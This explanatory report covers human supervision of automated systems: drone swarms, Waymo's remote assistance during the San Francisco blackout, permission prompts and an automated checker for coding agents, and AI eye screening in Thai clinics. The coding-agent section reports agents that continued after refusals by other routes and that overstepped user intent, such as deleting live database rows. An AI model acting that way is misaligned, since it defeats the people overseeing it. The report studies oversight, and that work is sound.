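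Taranta and colleagues divided the work around their swarm into five roles. One person set the mission's objectives, the commander gave the swarm its orders, and an engineer watched for faulty vehicles and network problems. An operations officer and field crews launched, recovered and repaired the vehicles. The figure of 174 vehicles per person counts only the commander.

### Advice for the person in charge

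Software can also support a supervisor by suggesting what to do next. Barr and colleagues built an advising agent for a simulated search in which one person supervised six drones over a town. The drones flagged possible victims, and the person had to approve each one. The person could also change the drones' height and speed and the detection confidence required for an alert. The agent offered up to three suggestions, which the person could ignore.

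To rank its suggestions, the agent had to predict how a mission would go after each possible action. An earlier system had done this by assuming that robots never broke down or needed supervision. Barr and colleagues instead used a small number of recorded missions by real people to make about 1,000 simulated variations, then trained a model on the results. Each simulated operator had the same average speed and error rates as the real one. In a check on ten operators, a clustering program grouped 58 of 60 simulated missions with the person they imitated.

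Participants then searched with and without the agent. With it, they found 20% more targets and covered 26.2% more of the area. They also changed the search settings 6.75 times per mission, compared with 2.25 without it, and 4.25 of those changes came directly from the agent's advice. The agent seems to have helped partly by reminding people of controls they rarely used. The gain in targets is less certain than the gain in area, because its p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test and would be about 0.08 in a two-sided one.

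The operators estimated that they could manage an average of 7.54 drones with the agent and 6.83 without it. Everyone had supervised six, so the experiment didn't test either number. Their workload ratings were almost the same, 57.5 with the agent and 58.9 without it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The drones, wind and trees were all simulated, and detectors may make more errors in real search areas. Barr and colleagues cite work by Manzini and Murphy in which detectors that did well on standard test images misidentified rocks and branches as people in the wild. More false alarms would interrupt operators more often and leave them less attention for the agent's advice. Similarly, in a preliminary trial, operators busy with drone alerts often missed the agent's messages, which were in a separate tab.

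Language models could let supervisors give orders in ordinary speech. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for firefighting, search and rescue, and monitoring industrial sites. One language-model agent breaks an instruction into smaller tasks, and others look up places on a map, schedule jobs, command the drones and summarise what happened. Conventional software does the spatial calculations and flight control. The operator previews the drones' actions and must approve them before they begin.

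Merritt and colleagues demonstrated the prototype with real ground robots and drones, but they report no measurements of its effect on operators. Speaking an order may be quicker than clicking through menus, but checking the preview takes time that the old controls didn't require. Fan-out will rise only if speaking saves more time than checking adds.

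## Robotaxis that ask remote staff for help

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. Unlike the supervisor of a team of search robots, who watches all of them and decides which one needs attention, Waymo's remote staff deal with a car only when its software requests help. A few dozen people can serve thousands of cars this way unless too many need help at once, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

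### How a car asks for help

Waymo described the process in a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026):

1. The driving software meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request. It may do so as an extra check even when it could confidently go on.
2. The request goes to a free agent who has passed the certification for that type of question.
3. The agent looks at the situation and sends back a piece of information or advice.
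4. The software uses the answer or rejects it, and the agent returns to a shared pool to wait for a request from another car.

The simplest tasks include checking whether a car is empty or clean, and the harder ones include suggesting a path around an obstacle. Remote staff see different things at different companies. Staff at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, see what the car's sensors pick up and what the car is about to do. Staff at Motional, another developer, see what the outside cameras and sensors pick up but can't see the cabin.

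Waymo's agents can't steer, brake or accelerate. The one partial exception is a tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour. By February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

In its public explanation, *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo says that the car makes the decisions. In one example, a remote agent suggested a path, and the car waited before taking it because a cyclist was about to cross. Waymo also says that the software resolves most of its own questions before an agent replies.

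In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) explained that its cars normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. A car that asks then waits until an agent answers, so the agent is in the loop for that decision, even though the car can reject the answer.

### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

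In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. About half were in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. No agent looks after particular cars, so this ratio is not a fan-out like those of the search-robot teams. Whether 70 people are enough depends on how often cars need an answer and how long each answer takes.

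Waymo doesn't disclose how often its cars request help, but a rough upper limit can be calculated from its other figures. The fleet made more than 400,000 trips a week, or about 40 a minute. If each request takes an agent 30 seconds, seventy agents could answer 140 requests a minute, or 3.5 per trip. The 30 seconds is a guess, since Waymo says only that answers take "a matter of seconds". The true average must be lower than this limit, or unanswered requests would accumulate.

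Waymo told Markey that it tracks requests by city and time of day, and uses projected trips and mileage to make sure it has enough staff. This is a sensible way to prepare for ordinary demand.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On Saturday 20 December, a substation fire contributed to a power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco. The following times come from Waymo's filing and from *Reply Comments* (2026), which the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) submitted on behalf of the city's emergency services.

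| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own buildings have lost power. Emergency dispatchers begin phoning its hotline |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual volume |
| 5:28 pm | Dispatchers phone about a car in the way of an ambulance |
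| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers phone about a car that is blocking a street near a fire |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At the fire, the first crew got through in four minutes, but a car blocked another crew. A dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo at 5:53. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, including one 53-minute call spent mostly on hold. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive.

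SFMTA counted 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA thinks the real numbers were higher, because staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic lights in the first hours of the outage. The city's records show cars getting in the way early in the afternoon, but those cars may have stopped for other reasons, so the two accounts could both be true. Even so, dispatchers had been phoning Waymo for nearly three hours by the time it suspended the service.

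### Counting cars and counting stops

Waymo's filing reports that the 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm had 1,593 "stoppage events". The regulator defines such an event as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car can't go on without outside help. A summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) puts the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500, but this figure counts stops rather than cars. The Voice of San Francisco, which covered a city hearing in March on the blackout, also points out that some cars must have stopped more than once.

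Waymo says that this count of stops includes cars held up by ordinary congestion, and that only a manual review could show whether a car needed the help it got.

In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Someone retrieved the car in at most 63 stops, and SFCTA puts the number at 63 or more, so 63 is probably right. Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic, but the 96% would include any car that stood in an intersection for half an hour before driving on, and Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted.

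In its first account of the blackout, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo stressed that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 stops happened at dark signals, that is fewer than one stop for every four successful crossings. The cars handled most intersections, but a few stopped cars are enough to jam a street.

### Why the queue grew so fast

Waymo's explanation is that requests for confirmation came in faster than agents could answer them. A simple calculation shows how quickly this can go wrong. Take 70 agents who need 30 seconds per request, so that they clear 140 a minute. If λ is the number of new requests a minute, the backlog after t minutes is

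backlog = (λ − 140) × t

as long as λ is above 140, and a car that joins the queue then waits for backlog / 140 minutes.

| New requests a minute | Backlog after 10 minutes | Wait for a car that joins then |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | Almost none |
| 150 | 100 | 43 seconds |
| 200 | 600 | 4.3 minutes |

At 100 requests a minute, about 50 agents are busy and 20 are free. At 200, the backlog grows by 60 a minute, and in less than five minutes the wait exceeds two minutes, the regulator's threshold for a stoppage event. If requests fall back to 100 a minute after ten minutes, the agents can clear only 40 old requests a minute, so the backlog of 600 lasts another 15 minutes.

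Staffing for average demand works if cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a fallen branch for one and a badly parked van for another. Fluctuations in demand then mostly cancel out. If requests arrive independently at an average of 100 a minute, more than 140 will arrive in a single minute only about once every eleven days, and the agents will catch up almost immediately.

In a blackout, the requests have a common cause. Hundreds of cars reach dark traffic lights at the same time and keep reaching them until the power returns. If 829 cars each request help once every eight minutes, they add about 100 requests a minute, enough to move the system from the first row of the table to the last. Records from ordinary days don't show this surge, however many a company collects.

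The power outage also affected the people who would normally deal with a stuck car. Waymo's buildings lost power, and its retrieval crews presumably had to drive through the same gridlock. Firefighters can move a car by hand, but the fire department had 58% more calls than on an average day.

A shortage of agents probably doesn't explain the longest delays, though. A waiting car doesn't keep adding requests, so the queue can't grow forever. If all 829 cars were waiting with one request each, and no other city needed help, 70 agents taking 30 seconds per request would clear them in about six minutes. A car that stood still for 40 minutes must have had another problem, unless requests took far longer than 30 seconds.

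In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that companies in this industry often sort and assign requests badly, which can make delays escalate beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Robotaxis also blocked one another, so an agent might have to free one car before advice to the next could help. Such cases take longer to handle. If the average handling time rose from 30 seconds to 45, the 70 agents could clear only 93 requests a minute, which is below the ordinary rate of 100.

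Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the blackout an "operational management failure". He thinks Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as cars began to have trouble. Smith is more critical of the design and asks what a car does while it waits. An unanswered question did little harm in the simulated drone hunt because the drone kept flying, but a car does harm while it waits in an intersection.

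### What Waymo changed and what it kept to itself

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment, and that they worked well in smaller outages. Those outages were much like laboratory tests because, although the cars and lights were real, there were never enough cars at dark lights at once to overload the agents.

The company has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights. It can also mark part of a city as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. At the hearing in March, Waymo's representatives apologised and described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

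In the example above, 100 agents could have kept up with 200 requests a minute, so hiring 30 more would also have worked. But a bigger fleet or an earthquake could produce far more requests, and marking the blackout area means that cars send fewer of them. The disadvantage is that cars now decide what to do at dark intersections without help more often. Waymo argues that the cars' own decisions were right in the vast majority of cases on 20 December.

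Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative at a regulator's conference on 9 January declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later Waymo published the figures of 829 cars and 1,593 stops. But SFCTA reports that at the March hearing the company still would not say how long cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it has per car in operation, or when it would have more capacity. Waymo has also not published the number of requests during the blackout, which is needed to test the queue explanation properly.

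### A prompt answer that was wrong

A fast answer from remote staff doesn't help if it is wrong. On 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

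Nobody was hurt, and five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus illegally. But the Waymo car had acted correctly at first, until the remote worker helping it gave it a reason to pass.

The incident also shows the limits of letting the car reject advice, because a wrong fact can be harder for it to catch than a dangerous instruction. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist is in the way, the car can detect the cyclist and reject the path. But it asked about the bus because it couldn't reliably identify what was ahead, so it had much less reason to overrule the answer.

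The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has not yet determined the probable cause. A remote agent who gets many easy questions may start answering out of habit, a problem better known from the use of coding agents, but nothing published so far shows that this happened here. Waymo measures its agents on both correctness and handling time, and improving one can worsen the other. After a mistake, it immediately withdraws the agent's certification and requires retraining, which addresses the individual agent but doesn't add a second check on the answers the car receives.

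Waymo had already recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 for a software update after several of them passed school buses, and the NTSB later began looking into another case from 25 March, as Talk1370 reported. Remote staff may not have been involved in these other cases.

### What other companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from his office, compares their answers. All seven declined to disclose how often staff help the cars.

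| Company | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? | Where staff work | Typical one-way network delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | US and Philippines | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, up to 10 mph | US | Not given |
| Zoox | No | US | Worst case 333 ms |
| Motional | No | US | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back |
| May Mobility | No | US | 100–140 ms |
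| Nuro | No | US | 200 ms |
| Aurora (trucks) | No | US | Not given |

Markey's office treats the network delay as a serious risk. It cites research finding that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. A quarter of a second hardly matters when the car has stopped to wait for an answer, and the wait for a free agent in the queue example was about a thousand times as long.

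The report also criticises Waymo for using staff abroad who don't hold US driving licences. This is a reasonable concern, since traffic rules differ between countries. It doesn't explain the error in Austin, though, because the agent was in Michigan. The report's stronger point is that the same incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its software drives, because the car resolves most of them before anybody answers. That may be true, but the number is still a good indicator of how many staff the company needs. At Motional, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This suggests that its cars have learned to get around obstacles, but the total number of requests could have risen even as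 that share fell.

The most useful differences concern what happens when staff can't keep up. Zoox monitors how busy its agents are and, if necessary, brings in more of them, transfers work to another centre or offers fewer rides, which limits demand before a queue forms. Aurora requires that a truck stay safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars can also pull over if they lose their connection to the staff, but in the blackout the connection seems to have worked and the agents were busy, so this fallback would not have helped.

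Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely, so they can move it out of a bad position without waiting for somebody to arrive. In a blackout this could clear some intersections, but remote driving takes an agent longer than answering a question and depends far more on a good connection. The blackout didn't test any of these alternatives. Tesla's San Francisco cars had human drivers on board, and Zoox offered only a limited service by invitation, according to Smart Cities Dive.

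### Later incidents and new rules

In July 2026, San Francisco had another failure in which a shared cause disabled multiple cars. Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo cars ran out of battery while idling in stalled holiday traffic, blocking streets for hours. Remote advice cannot move a car with a flat battery, so a company also needs enough staff on the ground.

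Lawmakers have focused mostly on emergencies. California's AB 1777 lets police cite the makers of driverless cars for traffic violations and requires companies to keep their cars out of emergency areas (Asperin, *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*, 2026). At the March hearing, a city supervisor said that the law allows 30 seconds for a response, while one dispatcher had spent about 50 minutes on the phone. Texas now requires licences and emergency response plans (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026).

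Another California law, SB 1246, allows fines of up to $10,000 if a driverless car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and requires stronger operator support from 2028 (IBTimes UK, *California Robotaxi Law 2028*, 2026). Thirty minutes is a generous limit. The ambulance delay in December might have exceeded it, but the city's records of the blocked fire crew cover only about 20 minutes. Still, the fine gives companies a reason to plan for unusually bad days as well as average ones.

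In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its cars an "imminent hazard" there (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and recalled its cars, which numbered over 4,400 according to Wilkins (2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). At least eight cars had entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Three more drove into lanes marked off with cones a few days after a software update meant to reduce the problem.

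A remote agent can prevent such an error only if the car requests help. If the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, the car will not send a request, so adding agents or improving their answers would not prevent the error.

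## Coding agents that ask permission before they act

A robotaxi sends its questions to staff whose job is to answer them, while a coding agent interrupts the person who started it.

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write software and run commands on a computer. Suppose a developer asks one to fix a failing test. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file. Other software carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next action. Within a few minutes, the agent might read twenty files, edit three, install a package and delete a folder.

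Developers can usually undo a bad edit because they keep earlier versions of their code. It is harder to recover from a command that deletes a customer database or sends a password to a public website. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that such an action may leave no trace in the finished code, so a developer who reviews only the code can miss it.

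### What a permission prompt asks

Many coding agents therefore ask permission first. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a Manual mode in which it stops and asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network (Anthropic's *permission modes* is the official guide). The user sees the proposed action and can approve it, refuse it, or approve it and tell the program not to ask about similar commands again.

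An agent that is refused permission for one action may still pursue the same goal another way. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed a developer who had refused several requests while an agent was debugging a program. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals.

The effect of approving a command can be just as uncertain. Most products show the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in setup.py, so a user can read the whole prompt and still not know what the command will do.

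*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect. (Some reports involved both.)

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Users approve almost every permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

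Anthropic suspects that many users click through by reflex, and calls the cause "approval fatigue". That is plausible, but the approval rate can't show it. Let p be the share of requests that a user ought to refuse, d the share of those that the user does refuse, and f the share of harmless requests that the user refuses as well. Then

approval rate = 1 − p × d − (1 − p) × f

Suppose 30 requests out of 1,000 are dangerous. A careful user who refuses only those 30 approves 97% of requests, but a careless user who refuses 30 at random has the same approval rate and stops only about one dangerous request. If only 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%, and a user who approves 97% refuses at least 29 harmless requests.

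Anthropic contrasts the 97% with how users treat plans. Claude Code can research a task and propose a plan before it edits anything, and users reject 39% of these plans. But rejecting a plan is much like returning a draft with comments, since the button is labeled "No, keep planning" and the user then explains what to change. A safe plan can still leave out a feature or use the wrong library.

Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers supports this reading. When asked why they step in while an agent is working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task, 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% said it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. The 39% figure therefore shows that people engage with plans, but not that they are good at finding danger in them.

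### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic tested how well people pay attention to permission requests by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Measuring attention requires knowing which requests are dangerous, so partway through each session Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

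Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automated check in Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a second language model reviews actions in place of the user. The check reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. It skips edits inside the project folder and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file.

The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the check stopped 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate did not change with session length.

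Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked only 6 that the check allowed. The other numbers follow from these:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the check could stop a command, together they would stop 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. This is synergy in the strict sense, since the check alone stopped 89.0%. But stopping those six additional commands requires someone to answer every prompt.

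People and the check also tended to catch the same commands. If their mistakes had been unrelated, people would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the check missed, but they caught only 6. The commands that the check missed were evidently harder for people too, which makes a person less useful as a backup.

The result also depends on whether the check or a person makes the final decision. If the check only flagged commands, and people treated those commands as they did in the experiment, they would block 137 of them (13%) and let the rest run. A warning would presumably make people more careful, but the experiment didn't test that.

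### How far to trust the 13.6%

With more than a thousand testers, chance could move the figure by only about two percentage points either way. How well the testers represent developers at work is less certain. They had no files of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than usual, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful.

Each tester saw only one planted command, which is realistic because dangerous requests are rare in ordinary use. But this means the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between people who saw the command early and other people who saw it late. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when each tester would see the command.

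The fall may be due to fatigue, or testers may have stopped expecting a dangerous prompt after 50 harmless ones, like the radiologists who missed more cancers when cancer was rare. A short break might relieve fatigue, but it wouldn't change that expectation.

The check's 89% should be read alongside its false alarm rate, because a check that blocked every command would score 100%. Anthropic had reported in March that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions. The check works in two stages. The first is quick and deliberately strict, and on its own would block 8.5% of harmless actions. The second reconsiders whatever the first flags, which removes most of the false alarms but also lets through more of the dangerous actions.

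The March tests also included 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Overreach like this is probably harder to catch than a planted command unrelated to the task.

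Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code and gains if people let it run for longer. But it also published the 17% figure, called it "the honest number" and wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. The gap in the experiment is also very large. Developers three times as attentive in their own projects as the testers would stop about 41% of the dangerous commands, still less than half of what the check stopped.

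People do much better in some other experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

| How participants gave permission | Unrequested actions stopped |
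|---|---|
| Approved or refused all 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Decided only the 10 actions that a model passed on | 53.9% |
| Set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") | 39.6% |

The model in the second group referred all seven unrequested actions to people, who approved 46% of them. The third group did worst, mainly because people chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which left the decision for later, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up for approval.

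Yan's task made review easier. Unrequested actions were common, each prompt described the action in plain language, and participants took less than two and a half minutes on average to decide on all 18. Many of the actions were harmless, and a sensible person might want some of them. For example, most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. The two experiments therefore measure different things, but Yan's result suggests that how often people catch bad requests depends heavily on the set-up, and 13.6% shouldn't be treated as a fixed limit on human attention.

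### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026, using only those that its safety systems had already flagged for review and that came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A language model scored each session for how much harm the agent did and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

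The comparison is weak because it covers only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode has six flagged sessions that involve serious harm. If the safety systems flag 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions in total, the rates are 6% and 2.4%, even though the number of harmful sessions is the same. A proper comparison would use the share of all sessions that were harmful, including unflagged ones.

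Users also choose a mode to suit the work. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about satisfied customers, an engineer at the software company Gusto describes leaving auto mode to work on live infrastructure and checking each action by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will have more serious accidents simply because people use them for riskier work.

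### A new default

Anthropic launched auto mode as an optional preview on 24 March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In current versions, sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, unless the user or organisation has chosen otherwise.

For most actions, the new default moves the user from in the loop to on the loop, meaning that the agent continues unless the check blocks an action or the user interrupts. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

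When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The user then has to judge a session that has gone badly, possibly after not watching it for an hour.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, and warns in its guide that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". The advice is sensible, but to follow it users must recognise high-stakes work beforehand and then read the prompts properly. Fewer prompts may not be enough, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

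### How developers supervise agents at work

Studies from outside Anthropic describe supervision more fully, though they mostly rely on developers' own accounts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. These developers set limits before the agent started, worked out a plan with it and reviewed the result, but rarely watched it work. Many gave the agent small tasks whose results were easy to check, which made watching less necessary.

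How much developers reviewed depended on the project. One developer approved every line of code for a larger system, because colleagues relied on knowing exactly what it did. Another, who was building a demonstration, was happy to let the agent "just run wild".

Reviewing an agent's code is slow because the developer didn't write it, and each correction may change other parts, which then need another review. The developers saved time with shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan or that code that passed its tests was correct. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, which employed the researchers and sells coding agents, so practice elsewhere may differ.

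Salerno and colleagues followed their 18 interviews with a survey, in which 107 people answered questions about permission requests. They could choose more than one answer:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges | 76.6% |
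| Look harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |

The last two rows describe a reasonable way to ration attention, as long as the prompt shows which requests are risky. The first row probably overstates how carefully people read prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) studied a much smaller group, but only 3 of its 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

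For this reason, Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a user's settled preference. Some permission systems use past decisions to predict future ones, so they would treat approvals given out of fatigue as a rule for later requests. Mitchell and colleagues raise a similar concern about training. If developers count approvals as successes, careless approvals could train agents to produce work that is easy to approve rather than correct.

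Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey from August and September 2026, 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For individual types of action, the share who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

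Wu and colleagues don't treat every approval without close review as a mistake, because a familiar, low-risk command may not need it. More worryingly, developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported more of these approvals than other developers did for six of the seven types of action, as did developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents. Of those who knew of such a problem, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. That gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents.

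Lack of time and energy may be part of the reason. In the same survey, 83% said agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of the ten supervision tasks very or extremely demanding. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

Self-reports can't show how many dangerous actions these developers let through. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that organisations occasionally plant known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. This would repeat the experiment with the testers, but on people doing their own jobs in projects they care about. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it would also be workplace surveillance. A manager could use the results to judge employees instead of fixing the prompts.

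## AI that reads medical images in clinics and screening programmes

When AI reads a medical image, the risk falls on a patient, whereas a developer who approves a bad command mostly puts their own project at risk. The result also depends on a chain of people and equipment. A nurse or radiographer takes the picture, the software analyses it, a specialist may check it, and the patient may have to travel for further tests. In Thailand, Google's eye screening had problems with other steps in this chain even though the software read usable pictures accurately. In Sweden and Germany, AI helped radiologists find more breast cancers, apparently without more false alarms.

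### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is retinal damage caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness if it is not caught early. Thailand has around 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Thailand's health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes for the condition every year.

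*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how eye screening worked in clinics before the AI was introduced. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and could usually tell whether something was wrong, but not how serious it was. They emailed normal-looking pictures to an eye doctor in batches covering several weeks, and typically heard back one or two weeks later. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking pictures by instant message and got an answer within days, or occasionally hours.

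Google's software could give a result in under ten minutes, with an accuracy above 90%. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) had earlier tested it on 25,326 Thai images, all good enough to grade, in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. That is a fair test of whether the software can read a usable image, but it can't show how often a busy clinic will produce one.

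Google's researchers observed the software in use in 11 clinics over eight months. It rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality images and set it to reject poor ones, since a blur or a dark patch can hide signs of disease. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light.

Under the study's original rules, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse thought the eyes looked healthy. Suppose a clinic screens 100 patients, and the software can't grade 20 of them and finds disease in 8 of the others. The clinic refers 28 people, 20 of them because of a poor picture. Some nurses tried to avoid such referrals by retaking or editing photographs, which made the queue longer.

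Slow internet connections caused a separate delay, because the software ran on remote computers and each clinic had to upload its images. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 am and the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that failed connections also forced clinics to reschedule appointments. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part, because they worried about the travel and cost if the software's result required a referral.

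These failures were in the service around the software, not in its reading of eye images, so an accuracy score doesn't measure them. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covers 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites between 2018 and 2020, where retinal specialists re-read every image. The software was right 94.7% of the time and the specialists 93.5%, a difference that could be chance, but the specialists missed significantly more disease. The software therefore remained accurate when it moved from the laboratory to the clinic.

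Faster screening also moves the bottleneck to specialist appointments. The sites in that study referred 31.5% of patients. If Thailand met its 60% screening goal and referred people at the same rate, about 850,000 patients a year would need an appointment, or more than 4,000 for each retinal specialist. Other eye doctors could see some of them, but patients may still wait a long time for treatment after getting a result in ten minutes.

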